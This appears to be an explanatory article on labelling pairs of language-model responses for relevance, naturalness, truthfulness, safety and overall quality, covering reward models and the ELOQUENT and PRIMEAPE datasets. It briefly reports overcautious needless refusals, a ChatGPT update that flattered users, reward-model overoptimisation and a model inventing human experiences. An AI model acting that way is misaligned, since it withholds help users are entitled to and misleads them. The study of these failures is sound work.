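# Labelling pairs of language-model responses on several criteria: relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality

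## What a preference label is and why one verdict was split into several

Preference labelling turns human judgements about text into data. A language model (a program that writes text in reply to an instruction) produces two responses to the same instruction. A person called an annotator reads them side by side and records which one is better, and this recorded choice is a preference label. In the simplest form, the annotator gives one verdict per pair. In a more detailed form, which took shape from about 2019, annotators judge separately which response is more truthful, which is less harmful and which is best overall. These verdicts can differ, since a response to a medical question can be kind and fluent but give the wrong dosage.

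### From a choice to a trained model

A single label is of little use, so researchers collect thousands of them, either to rank models by how often their responses win or to train a model to write responses that people like better. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, for example, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI used labels to train a model to write short summaries of posts on the discussion site Reddit.

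They first sampled summaries from several sources and paid people to pick the better of two, which gave them about 64,800 comparisons. They then trained a reward model on those choices. A reward model is a language model with one extra output, a single number, and training adjusts it until the number tends to be higher for the summary the person picked. Finally, the summary-writing model produced a summary, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement-learning procedure adjusted the summary-writing model to produce summaries that scored higher. They repeated this for a million summaries, far more than they could have paid people to read. People preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

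The reward model only approximates the annotators' judgments, though, and training hard against it exposes its errors. When Stiennon and colleagues trained too hard against an earlier version, its scores kept rising while people liked the summaries less and less. The decline began as they weakened a penalty for straying too far from the original model, which keeps the summaries close to the kind the reward model was trained on. Their larger reward model was also biased toward longer summaries. Where a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model gave the shorter version the higher score 63% of the time, against 76% for human evaluators. Confusion in the labels or errors in the model fitted to them can carry over into the trained system.

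Human annotators are slow and cost money, so researchers also use large language models (LLMs) to compare responses. An LLM judge reads the instruction and the two responses and gives a verdict. Researchers can use its verdicts, like human ones, to train a reward model or produce a ranking, so it is important to know how often they match what a person would have chosen.

### The formula behind the scores

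To fit a reward model, one needs a rule that links two scores to the chance of a choice. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and σ, the sigmoid function, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.73, so about 73 annotators in 100 should pick A. Equal scores give 50%. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give 73% again, because only the difference counts. The zero point is therefore arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues shifted all their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

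The scores are fitted using a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the annotator's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picks A and 1.31 if the annotator picks B. In the second case, training moves the two scores closer together or swaps their order. Because the penalty is averaged over thousands of pairs, the scores move towards values that fit the human choices as a whole.

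The same arithmetic can rank whole models. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, collected about 6,000 comparisons at the AI company Anthropic and used this penalty to compute Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time. The ratings rose steadily with model size up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but hardly changed between 13 and 52 billion. Preference scores depend on the annotators as well as the text, and the researchers attributed the plateau to the labels rather than to the two largest models being equally good. The annotators were crowd workers with brief instructions and a reason to finish quickly.

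Each response also gets only one score, so r(A) and r(B) can't show that A is more accurate and B is more complete. Annotators who care more about accuracy will pick A, the others will pick B, and the two scores will move closer together, as if the responses were much alike.

### Why people compare and do not give marks

Marks out of ten show how good each response is as well as which is better, but they vary with the annotator and the study. *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) describes these problems in chatbot research, where annotators commonly talked to a chatbot and then marked it on a four- or five-point scale. Some annotators mark more generously than others, and some use the whole scale while others stay near the middle. Marks also depend on which systems an annotator sees first, so marks from different studies are not generally comparable, and every new chatbot has to be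 evaluated alongside the old ones. When an annotator compares two responses directly, any generosity applies to both and cancels out. Careless annotators are also easier to catch, because researchers can include a pair with an obvious answer and see who gets it wrong.

Comparisons were modestly more sensitive than marks. In one set of ten match-ups among four chatbots and a human, comparisons produced a statistically significant winner in eight and marks in six. For two other chatbots that were closely matched, comparisons separated the pair within the annotator hours that Li and colleagues considered, but marks did not.

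A comparison doesn't show whether either response is any good, since annotators can pick a winner from two wrong answers. It usually doesn't show the size of the gap either. The annotators at OpenAI recorded their confidence on a nine-point scale, but the formula for fitting the reward model used only which summary they had picked. Annotators also often disagree about which response is better. In the OpenAI training data, they agreed with each other 72% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The researchers also disagreed often, agreeing among themselves only 73% of the time on one subset of the pairs, so the disagreement wasn't a failing of hired labour. Stiennon and colleagues attribute much of the noise to the comparisons being difficult and subjective. Some of it arises because two careful people can see the same strengths and faults in a pair and weigh them differently.

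### How the single verdict came apart

Chatbot researchers took the first of three steps. Li and colleagues showed annotators two whole conversations, told them to attend to one speaker in each, and asked a single question with two possible answers. The question could be about how engaging, interesting, human or knowledgeable the speaker was. The best wording for engagingness was "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" The researchers tried thirteen wordings and kept those on which annotators agreed most. Annotators agreed 70% of the time when asked which speaker was more boring, and 87% when told to suppose that one speaker was interesting and the other boring, and then to name the interesting one. The test was small, with one hand-picked pair of conversations per task and about twenty annotations per wording, so the gap comes to three or four people. Other researchers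 still adopted the wordings, and *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) reused two of them unchanged.

The results depended on which question annotators were asked. One chatbot in the study could look up facts in Wikipedia. Human speakers beat it 62% of the time when annotators judged who was more engaging, but only 47% of the time when they judged who was more knowledgeable. Asking only "which is better?" would have combined these two judgments using weights that nobody had chosen. However, annotators answered only one question per trial, so the method did not produce a set of verdicts from one person on one pair.

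OpenAI's summarisation project came closer to that, though only in evaluation. For the comparisons that trained the reward model, annotators gave one verdict. Their instructions listed six things to consider, from capturing the essence of the post down to matching its style, with more weight on those near the top, and admitted that there were no firm rules for trading one off against another. To find out what the trained model had become better at, Stiennon and colleagues then had annotators mark summaries from 1 to 7 on four "axes":

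- Coverage: how much of the important information in the post the summary includes.
- Accuracy: whether the summary's statements match the post. Any unsupported statement, however small, capped the mark at 5.
- Coherence: how easy the summary is to understand on its own.
- Overall quality: how well the summary represents the post, taking in the other three and anything else the annotator finds important.

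These were scores rather than comparisons, but they covered specific qualities alongside an overall judgement, as the later five-criterion scheme does. The separate scores showed that training on human choices had improved the summaries on every axis, and most of all on coverage, which a single overall score could not have revealed.

One of their examples shows what a single verdict leaves out. A bride-to-be had written about her dread of shopping for a dress without her mother, who left when she was fourteen, and about trouble with her bridesmaids. Summary A mentioned both the dresses and the bridesmaids but described her as unsure whether to try dresses on, which she never quite said. Summary B was entirely accurate but covered only her fear of bursting into tears and offending her future mother-in-law. Four annotators chose A and three chose B. The researchers picked this pair out of ten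 disputed ones because the more accurate summary covered less, so it isn't evidence of how common such cases are. But they usually collected one label per pair, so the training data for a pair like this would have held only "A" or "B", without the reason for the choice.

Prompts for LLM judges later reused the project's four axes. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), an early attempt to replace human labels with a language model's, used one prompt that instructed the model to consider the coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality of two summaries and explain which was better. In that prompt's worked example, the second summary scores higher than the first on coverage, 8 to 6, but lower overall, 4 to 7, because it is less coherent and less accurate. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) includes a prompt with the same four headings and much of the 2020 wording.

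A general assistant's responses are harder to judge than a summary because there is often no source text to check them against. Askell and colleagues proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, asks for details it lacks and redirects an ill-informed request. An honest one gives accurate information and expresses the right amount of doubt, so that claims it makes with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. A harmless one is not offensive or discriminatory and refuses to assist with dangerous acts. The researchers expected these criteria to conflict, most obviously when a user wants help with something that would hurt other people.

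Askell and colleagues keep helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness apart for practical reasons. They grant that helpfulness and harmlessness are the same criterion if being harmed is never in a person's interest and failing to do something in a person's interest always harms them. They separate the two because people find it easier in practice to distinguish active harm from withholding a benefit. They argue that honesty also follows from the other two, given that people value it, but that it is important and distinct enough to be listed separately. They also considered a fourth h, "handleable", for an assistant that responds to feedback and carries out instructions as intended. On this account, the list is a practical aid to judgement, and some overlap between its items is to be expected.

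In practice, annotators were typically told to pick the "most helpful and honest" response, an instruction that combines two qualities in one verdict and doesn't mention harm. Only a small test set of ready-made comparisons separated the three criteria, with about fifty comparisons for each plus a group called "other". The triad has lasted as a definition of the goal. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) adopted it as a pragmatic definition of an aligned assistant, one that acts as people want it to, and *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses it as the standard for grading a model's stated goals.

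### The five-criterion scheme

Researchers at the University of Oslo and the data-labelling company Toloka AI developed the scheme in which annotators compare the same pair of responses on all the criteria at once. *Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab* (Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on it, in which teams built systems to predict human verdicts and explain them. Annotators compared 1,242 pairs of English responses on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote a reason for each choice. With colleagues at the university MBZUAI and the company Nebius AI, the group then extended the collection to 2,205 pairs in seven languages, which *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) uses to test twelve LLM judges. The researchers intend the labels for evaluation only and warn that using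 them to train judges or reward models "would contaminate the benchmark", since a judge trained on the human verdicts can score well by memorising them.

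## How a pair of responses is labelled, step by step

One response pair in the data from ELOQUENT Lab's 2025 competition answers the question "What is the capital of Australia?" Response A names Canberra in a single sentence. Response B opens with the same sentence and continues for about 150 words on the city's location, history and public buildings. The lab published the annotator's five verdicts and reasons as a sample. The pair is a convenient example because anyone can check the facts.

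### Where the pairs come from

For the English part of PRIMEAPE, Mikhailov and colleagues took 100 instructions from AlpacaEval, a public set of test instructions for chat models. They preferred instructions whose responses a person could assess without specialist training, such as explaining how polar bears stay warm or how to comfort a friend whose dog has died. They added 25 requests to summarise short news articles. Researchers and annotators translated 20 of the 100 instructions by hand into the other six languages (French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian Bokmål and Yoruba), so all seven languages share those 20.

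Five models then answered each instruction. Pairing each response with every other gives 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs per instruction, so the 125 English instructions produced 1,250 pairs and the 120 translated ones produced 1,200. Each response appears in four of the ten pairs, so one poor response can lose four comparisons. The 2,450 pairs contain only 1,225 different responses, which makes the collection less varied than it would be if every pair had two new responses.

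The English responses came from 2023 and 2024 versions of GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Tulu 2. Responses in the other languages mostly came from newer models, the latest from early 2025. A difference between the English and Hindi labels may therefore come from the models or the mix of tasks as well as the language. All of these models are well behind those of late 2026, and the labels reflect the faults of that earlier generation.

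### The annotators and their training

The team had a lead with a background in computational linguistics and 15 annotators at Toloka. All had native or near-native command of the languages they worked in and had made this kind of data before. Of the eleven who answered a voluntary survey, ten were between 20 and 39, ten had a university degree, seven were Black or African, and nine had several native languages, including English. Mikhailov and colleagues acknowledge that the judgements of such a small team may not represent wider linguistic and cultural expectations. This matters most for questions of taste, such as which response is more human-like.

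Each annotator first completed five training examples. Zoia Butenko, the University of Oslo researcher who led the work on the English pairs, checked that they had understood the task before letting them start. In *Modeling human preference*, an article for Toloka, she recalls giving detailed feedback on every training submission. Annotators still kept sending questions in the early stages, and the team refined the guidelines as the work went on, so early and late verdicts may follow slightly different rules.

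The team also limited each annotator to 30 pairs a day, because some people were completing many more than others and it worried about bias. At 12 minutes a pair, the average in the submission records, 30 pairs take six hours. The limit slows prolific annotators but doesn't cap their share of the total. In the 2025 English data, the average annotator completed 87 pairs, which someone working at the limit could finish in three days.

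### What the annotator does with a pair

The annotator receives one pair at a time and reads the instruction first. Under the guidelines, they reject the pair if the instruction is unclear or requires specialist knowledge, if they are unsure they can judge it, or if checking the facts would take more than 15 minutes. In Butenko's account of the English work, annotators also skipped any pair that would take more than 30 minutes in total.

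The annotator next reads the two responses, looking for unsafe content, contradictions, factual errors and problems with the language, and rejects the pair if either model has refused to respond. To check the facts in the Canberra pair, the annotator looks up when Australia chose the site, who designed the city and which institutions are there.

The annotator then works down the screen through relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Each criterion has its own question, a row of buttons and a box for two or three sentences of explanation. The guidelines prohibit vague reasons, text copied from the responses and explanations written with AI. Finally, the annotator can add a comment before proofreading everything and submitting it.

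Annotators are supposed to judge each criterion independently. Butenko explains that the team wanted to reveal trade-offs, such as a response that is false but natural and convincing. But the same person answers all five questions in one sitting and in a fixed order, and only the annotator's own discipline keeps the earlier answers from influencing the later ones. The question about overall quality comes last, after the annotator has written four explanations of what is good or bad about the two responses.

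### What the rejection rules leave out

Annotators rejected 245 of the 2,450 pairs, exactly a tenth, but the rejections were very uneven:

| Language | Pairs produced | Rejected | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,250 | 8 | 1,242 |
| Spanish | 200 | 114 | 86 |
| French | 200 | 97 | 103 |
| Norwegian | 200 | 26 | 174 |
| Hindi, Urdu and Yoruba together | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Total | 2,450 | 245 | 2,205 |

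The six translated sets started from the same 20 instructions and used the same five models, so the difficulty of the instructions can't explain why annotators rejected more than half of the Spanish pairs and none of the Hindi ones. The responses differed between languages, and some may have been worse or included more refusals. It seems at least as likely that the few annotators for some languages applied the rules more strictly than those for others. Either way, the Spanish and French labels cover only the pairs their annotators were willing to judge.

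The rules also limit what the verdicts can show. When a model refuses a dangerous request, its response is typically safer but less relevant than the other one, which is a very clear conflict between two criteria. Annotators had to reject such pairs. The time limit on fact-checking similarly restricts the truthfulness verdicts, mostly to errors that a careful non-specialist can find within 15 minutes. The data probably excludes subtle mistakes about drug interactions or tax law. Mikhailov and colleagues cite these exclusions as the reason PRIMEAPE is not a comprehensive safety benchmark.

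### Review and cost

After submission, the lead reviews the work in English, French and Spanish, and annotators review each other's work in the remaining languages. Reviewers see the finished verdict and the reason for it, so they can catch a slip or a vague explanation, but they don't judge the pair independently. Only one annotator labelled each pair, so the researchers could not measure inter-annotator agreement, which is how often two people working separately give the same verdict. This is a serious gap, given how often the annotators in OpenAI's summarisation project disagreed.

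Annotators earned $25 an hour on average, so a 12-minute pair cost $5. The 2,205 pairs took 441 hours and cost about $11,000. Each pair has five verdicts, so each verdict and its written reason cost $1. These figures cover only the annotators' pay for the released pairs, not the lead's time, the training examples, the reviews or the time annotators spent on pairs they rejected. In their 2025 overview, Mikhailov and colleagues give the pay for the English work as $15 an hour, at which an English pair would cost $3.

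At $5 a pair, a set as large as OpenAI's summary comparisons would cost over $300,000. LLM judges are far cheaper. Mikhailov and colleagues estimate they spent at least $660 on 396,900 judge requests, about a sixth of a cent each, and a single request can return all five verdicts. At these prices, a few thousand careful human labels are more useful for checking the judges than for training a model directly.

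### From "both good" and "both bad" to a tie

*REPA* (Pugachev, Fenogenova and colleagues, 2025), an earlier test of LLM judges in Russian, let annotators who couldn't pick a winner answer "both good" or "both bad". The ELOQUENT competition had the same options. According to Butenko, annotators could also answer "I don't know".

The 2026 release has only the labels A, B and tie. Its English pairs come from the 2025 work, so the researchers presumably merged "both good" and "both bad" into "tie" for those pairs. The interface shown in the 2026 paper still has an "I am not sure" button, but the released labels don't show when an annotator was unsure about a criterion.

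One argument for the merger is that "tie" only requires a comparison, while "both are good", as the option read in 2025, also requires a judgement of whether each response is good enough. If both responses are good and B is slightly better, one annotator might reasonably choose B and another "both are good". ELOQUENT Lab defined the label more narrowly, as "both responses are equally good", but an annotator looking at the button could easily miss the difference.

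The merger also does little harm when the labels are used to fit a standard reward model, because the Bradley-Terry formula gives the same result for two responses of equal quality whether both are excellent or both are terrible.

The loss is greater for anyone who wants to know whether the responses were fit to use. If both responses give the wrong dose of a medicine, an annotator using the four-option scheme marks them "both bad" for truthfulness, but one using the three-option scheme marks a tie, just as if both doses were right. The annotator's written reason should still mention the error, but a researcher would have to read the reasons, or have a program interpret them, to find out how often both responses were wrong.

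*Predicting Human Preferences using a Multi-head BERT Classifier* (Andresen, Hyrve and Løvaas, 2025), a paper by participants in the competition, gives percentages for the original labels on the 99 English pairs that the organisers released for development. These work out at 7 pairs with "both bad" and 20 with "both good" on naturalness, and 4 and 13 on overall quality, so about a quarter of the ties on these two criteria meant that both responses were poor. Merging the two labels hides much less on relevance and truthfulness, where "both bad" accounted for 2 pairs each, against 67 and 85 for "both good". Nobody chose "both bad" on safety. These numbers are small and come only from English pairs that had already passed the rejection rules.

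### Five verdicts on the Canberra pair

The annotator preferred the one-sentence response on every criterion except safety:

- Relevance: A. It answers the question concisely. B goes beyond what the user asked, and although the details may be helpful, they could overwhelm the user.
- Naturalness: A. A short answer suits a direct question, and the additional details make B seem less natural. The annotator nevertheless found B's flow, structure and word choice natural.
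- Truthfulness: A. The annotator considered A accurate and B unreliable, citing inaccuracies "such as the year Canberra was named Australia's capital".
- Safety: both good. Neither response contains bias, offensive language or dangerous information.
- Overall quality: A. It is concise, gets straight to the point and avoids B's inaccuracies.

The reason for the truthfulness verdict is wrong. Response B gives 1908 as the year Australia selected Canberra as its capital. According to the National Capital Authority's *History of the National Capital*, the House of Representatives chose the Yass-Canberra district over Dalgety on 8 October 1908, by 39 votes to 33. The Parliament of Australia's *Seat of Government Act 1908*, which placed the seat of government in that district, received royal assent on 14 December. The Parliamentary Education Office's short history of the law, also titled *Seat of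 Government Act 1908*, gives 14 December as the date Canberra was chosen as the capital.

Response B is about the selection of the site, and 1908 is the usual and correct date for that, although the Act settled only the district. The surveyor Charles Scrivener recommended the Canberra valley as the best site within it in May 1909. The annotator, who wrote about the year Canberra was "named" the capital, may have been thinking of 1913, when the governor-general's wife, Lady Denman, announced the city's name at a ceremony described in the National Capital Authority's *Siting and Naming Canberra*.

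The annotator wrote of "inaccuracies" in the plural but identified only this one. Two of B's other statements are a little loose, but neither is a clear error and the annotator mentioned neither. B credits Walter Burley Griffin and Marion Mahony Griffin together with winning the design competition in 1912, whereas the National Capital Authority's timeline lists the winning entry under Walter's name alone. B also describes the site as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne. In the Authority's fuller account, the compromise was with the government of New South Wales, which had refused to support Dalgety and wanted a site closer to Sydney. A better verdict on truthfulness would have been "Both good", which is a tie in the 2026 scheme.

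The lead checked the English annotations by hand, so the mistake also got through review. One pair can't show how often this happens, but it suggests a practical safeguard, which is to make sure that annotators cite a source whenever they check a fact. Butenko says that they had to do this, but the reason for this verdict has no source. In a sample pair from the 2026 paper, about the first film of the actor Chris Tucker, the annotator chose the response that gave *House Party 3* and added a link to his Wikipedia page, which a reviewer can check in a minute. To catch the error about Canberra, a reviewer would have had to doubt the annotator and look up the date.

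Errors like this affect the tested systems' scores, because the researchers count a prediction as correct if it matches the human label. On this pair, a system would have lost the point by using accurate knowledge of the history to predict "both good" for truthfulness, and gained it by picking the shorter response only because it was shorter.

The overall verdict may well stay the same after the correction, because the annotator also cited concision, and many users would prefer a short answer to a short question. But without the mistaken date, the only objection to Response B is its length, which the annotator counted against it three times, under relevance, naturalness and overall quality.

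## What each criterion asks

Whether the annotator of the Canberra pair was right to count length three times depends on what each criterion covers. Mikhailov and colleagues published shortened guidelines in 2026, with one question and a one-line hint per criterion. According to Butenko, the annotators also had detailed definitions, signs to watch for and advice on what to avoid. She words some of the questions differently for the 2025 English pairs, which make up 56% of the collection.

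### Relevance

The annotator answers the question "Which response better follows the instruction and completes the user's request?", with a hint to consider whether each response covers the whole instruction. A response is weaker on this criterion if it skips part of the request, answers a different question or ignores a limit the user set.

Suppose a user asks how many legs spiders and ants have. Response A is "A spider has eight legs and an ant has six", and Response B is "A spider has eight legs". Both are true, natural and harmless, but B answers only half the question. A is better on relevance, and the two tie on naturalness, truthfulness and safety.

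A false answer can still be relevant. In the published pair about Chris Tucker's first film, one response names the wrong film, yet the annotator marked relevance as a tie because both responses "completely address the prompt". That seems right, because if a response were also marked less relevant for being false, the relevance label would partly repeat the truthfulness label, and collecting both would be less useful.

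Extra correct detail is harder to judge, because the published hint covers only what a response leaves out. If someone asks for Australia's capital, one annotator might feel that background on Canberra makes the answer more complete, while another feels that the person just wants the name. How much detail is relevant depends on the request. Someone who asks how to boil an egg probably wants to know that six minutes gives a soft yolk, even if they didn't mention yolks, but not how farmers keep hens. If they asked for a single sentence, even useful extras break the instruction. Without a rule for such cases, an annotator's general preference for long or short answers can easily be mistaken for a judgement about relevance.

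Pugachev and colleagues avoided the problem in their Russian data by asking two questions. Under "request following", annotators chose the response that better followed the user's request. Under "relevance", they chose the one with "less redundant information". The short Canberra answer would tie on request following and win on relevance. Covering more ground can help a response on relevance in the five-criterion scheme but can only hurt it in the Russian data, so the two projects' relevance results aren't comparable.

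### Naturalness

For naturalness, the question is "Which response is more human-like?", with a hint to consider the flow and tone of the language. In Butenko's account of the 2025 work, annotators also considered whether a response looked AI-generated.

Suppose a user asks what to cook with eggs and spinach, and two responses differ only in naturalness. Response A is "Make an omelette. Wilt the spinach, then pour the beaten eggs over it." Response B is "Certainly! Here's a dish that utilises eggs and spinach: an omelette. First, wilt the spinach. Next, pour the beaten eggs over it." Both give the same recipe, but A sounds more like a person talking.

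Butenko reports that some annotators struggled to judge naturalness because language models already wrote so much like humans. When both responses are smooth and grammatical, annotators have little basis for deciding which is more human-like. The team therefore told them to look for "AI-sounding" phrases, such as "Certainly! Here's…". Annotators can point to these phrases in a response, and reviewers can check that they are there.

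The disadvantage of relying on stock phrases is that they are habits of particular models. A newer model might drop "Certainly!" but still write stiffly, or pick up new habits that aren't on anyone's list. Human customer-service staff write "Certainly!" too. A reward model trained on verdicts that rely on such phrases could learn to penalize an opening word and learn very little about good writing.

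Butenko also recalls discussions about where "human-like" ends and "too human-like" begins, though she doesn't report that the team found an answer. The difficulty is clear in one instruction from the collection, "Can you think and feel like a human?" A model could reply, "Of course, I cried at a film last night." A labeller who took the naturalness question literally would choose this reply because a person might well write it, but coming from a language model it is a fabrication. Another model could reply, "I'm a language model, so I've never been to the cinema." Many users would prefer this reply, even though it plainly looks AI-generated.

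"Human-like" is hard to apply because it combines resemblance to a human writer with good writing. These qualities favour the same response when a model writes badly, since garbled text has neither. They can conflict once models write well, because people also ramble, make typing errors and use slang. One workable reading treats the more natural response as the one that would sound better coming from a considerate person, and counts invented human experiences against a response under truthfulness.

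LLM judges use yet another definition of naturalness. The prompt that Mikhailov and colleagues used for five of the seven languages defines it as "fluent, human-like language" and doesn't mention stock phrases. A judge could apply that definition carefully and still disagree with an annotator who marked a response down for "Certainly!".

### Truthfulness

For "Which response is more truthful?", annotators should prefer accurate and factually consistent responses. Butenko calls this criterion objective. In the simplest pair, there is one fact to check. Response A dates the fall of the Berlin Wall to November 1989, and Response B dates it to November 1987. Both answer the question in equally natural and harmless language, so they differ only in truthfulness.

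Many instructions make truthfulness harder to judge. The collection includes a request for a funny and inspiring Women's Day poem, which may contain no factual claims. It also includes the question "What if the Black Death had not occurred in the 14th century?" An annotator can check what a response says about the real plague but can't look up what would have happened without it. On such pairs, a tie on truthfulness may mean only that there was nothing to check.

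Consistency matters as well as accuracy. In the Chris Tucker pair, the losing response calls *Friday* his first film and then says that it was not his debut. Even an annotator who had never heard of Tucker would know that one of these claims was false. Pugachev and colleagues classify such cases as "contradiction", a separate error type from "factuality".

The hardest choice is between a short answer with no errors and a long one with a single false detail. Suppose A makes one claim, which is true, and B makes twenty, of which nineteen are true. There are several ways to decide which is more truthful:

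- By number of errors, A wins by none to one.
- By share of true claims, A wins by 100% to 95%.
- By number of true claims, B wins by nineteen to one.
- By seriousness, it depends on the error. A wrong founding date for a town does little damage, but a wrong dose of medicine could outweigh the nineteen true claims.

The published hint doesn't specify which of these methods to use. The most natural reading favours A, since B's additional facts can earn credit under relevance or overall quality. But this reading also rewards saying very little. Truthfulness needs to be used alongside relevance, because a model trained on truthfulness verdicts alone could learn to answer everything with "It depends on several factors", which is almost never false.

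Other projects have set firmer rules. Pugachev and colleagues told annotators that any error counted as a bad performance, regardless of how many there were. This settles the example in A's favour, but it also makes a response with one error and another with ten "both bad". OpenAI capped any summary with an unsupported statement at 5 out of 7, which left room to score worse ones lower. A similar compromise for comparisons would be to prefer a response without errors and, if both have errors, the one whose errors matter less.

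### Safety

For safety, the annotator answers "Which response is less harmful?" and should prefer respectful, non-harmful and non-offensive responses. The criterion therefore covers both offensive text and dangerous advice. If a user asks how to light a charcoal barbecue, Response A might recommend firelighters and Response B petrol. Both methods work, and both answers can be clear and natural, but following B could seriously injure the user.

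The safety criterion is less clear about whose safety counts. In Butenko's wording, annotators considered whether a response was "safe for users" and whether it contained potentially harmful or offensive material. The 2026 question doesn't single out users. The difference matters when a response helps the user harm someone else, for example by pressuring a former partner into a meeting. Such a response may be safe for the user, so an annotator who thinks only of users could miss the problem. By Butenko's account, the team also discussed what annotators should treat as offensive or dangerous.

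One solution is to define harm separately for different kinds of request, as Feng, Ding and colleagues (2025) do in *SaMer* for an automatic evaluator of LLM responses. When a user wants a legal document, a harmless response doesn't mislead them or expose them to legal trouble. For questions about laboratory experiments, a harmless response protects people and the environment, and in casual conversation it mainly avoids offence.

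A needless refusal is the other difficult case. The text itself is about the least harmful a model can write, but it may delay urgent help, as when a parent asks what to do after a child has swallowed a button battery and the model declines to discuss medical matters. Under the rejection rules, annotators did not have to decide how to judge a refusal if it was outright, but they did if the model was only evasive. Butenko's example of a trade-off is a response that avoids a disturbing topic and is therefore safe but low in relevance.

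On that view, which follows Askell and colleagues' distinction between causing harm and withholding a benefit, excessive caution does not count against a response on safety. Only the relevance and overall verdicts can reflect it. A model trained on the safety verdicts alone could therefore refuse everything without being penalised. Pugachev and colleagues made refusal a separate error type, with the question "If the request is reasonable, which response does not refuse to answer?" Annotators then have to decide what is reasonable, but they can mark a needless refusal as a fault without calling it harmful.

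### Overall quality

The final question is "Which response is best?", with a hint to consider which is more helpful and satisfactory for the user. Butenko describes this criterion as almost entirely subjective, with annotators free to decide what matters most. They have no weights to apply and can prefer a response that lost on most of the specific criteria.

Labellers can also use overall quality to choose a winner when two responses tie on the other criteria. If a user wants a name for a bakery, "The Early Loaf" and "Bread Shop" are both relevant, natural and harmless, and neither is true or false, but most people would still prefer one. Overall quality includes wit, layout, warmth and anything else the specific criteria leave out.

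The hint is hard to apply when the more "helpful" response isn't the more "satisfactory" one. For example, a user might be excited about putting all their savings into one company's shares. If response A congratulates them and response B explains the risk, A may please them more, but B is more likely to help. Butenko mentions a ChatGPT update that made it agree with and praise almost anything, until it was nearly useless. Since the annotator isn't the user, they have to guess both what the user wants to hear and what would be good for the user.

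Pugachev and colleagues also asked annotators for an overall choice, but they described it as subjective, without strict rules, and told annotators to rely on their own preferences. A Russian annotator could therefore vote against a correct answer just because they found it dull. Under the five-criterion hint, the same annotator should instead consider whether the user would have found it dull.

### Ten narrow error types

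The boundary cases arise partly because each broad criterion covers several qualities. Pugachev and colleagues divided quality more finely in REPA, their Russian collection. They gathered 1,003 requests of nine kinds, from writing stories to extracting facts, and paired responses from six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Three native speakers independently judged each pair on ten error types and overall, without knowing which models had written the responses. They gave 33,099 verdicts in total, or 33 per pair, compared with five per pair in the five-criterion scheme.

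The error types correspond roughly to the broad criteria as follows:

| Five-criterion scheme | Nearest error types in the Russian data |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Request following, relevance (redundant information), refusal, sudden interruption |
| Naturalness | Fluency, repetition, code-switching (an unexpected change of language) |
| Truthfulness | Factuality, contradiction |
| Safety | Harmfulness |

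The researchers kept a label if at least two of the three annotators had chosen it. There was such a majority for every pair on harmfulness, contradiction and refusal, and for about 96% of pairs on repetition and fluency. The figures were lower for relevance (90.4%), factuality (89.3%) and the overall choice (89.0%), so the paper's summary overstates agreement by reporting 95% or more for every criterion. A majority is also easy to reach, since three people choosing at random among the four possible answers would produce one 62.5% of the time. The perfect scores may mostly mean that few responses were harmful or contradictory and everyone clicked "both good". Even so, the annotators seem to have agreed more readily on specific faults than on facts or overall quality.

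The finer division also showed that the best model overall wasn't the best on every criterion. Under each of the three rating methods used, a Llama 2 chat model came first overall and on request following, factuality, repetition and sudden interruption. No Llama 2 model came first on code-switching, harmfulness, fluency, contradiction or refusal under any method. ruGPT-3.5, a model specialised for Russian, came first on fluency under two of the methods.

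These rankings are rough, since the three methods produced the same winner on only two of the ten error types, and the models are now outdated. The list of errors may become outdated too. Pugachev and colleagues drew it from the faults of the open models of the time and acknowledge that later models may not share them. Breaking off mid-word, for example, is a typical failure of small, early models. Broad criteria stay useful longer because annotators can apply them to new faults. The Oslo team, for instance, added "Certainly! Here's…" to its guidance on naturalness. The Russian project's annotators could report unlisted errors only in a comment.

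### Criteria chosen for each request

A fixed list applies the same criteria to a poem and a tax question. Feng and colleagues argue that creative writing calls for originality, while a technical answer calls for accuracy and practicality. They defined 36 kinds of request and 42 criteria, and three graduate students chose the criteria for each kind and gave them specific definitions. Medical advice has 16 criteria, including accuracy, feasibility and willingness to admit uncertainty. Casual conversation has 14, including humanlike touches such as emotion and appropriate use of emojis.

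GPT-4o, rather than people, produced the training labels by comparing 135,402 pairs of responses on the criteria for each request, so the data reflect that model's preferences. Feng and colleagues used the labels to train an evaluator on top of an 8-billion-parameter language model. One component chooses the criteria for a request, another scores the response on each of them, and a third assigns weights that add up to 1. The overall score is the weighted sum. If creativity has a weight of 0.5, relevance 0.3 and style 0.2, a poem with scores of 4, 3 and 5 gets 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.9. The trained evaluator sensibly gave creativity the most weight in creative writing and logic the most in legal documents.

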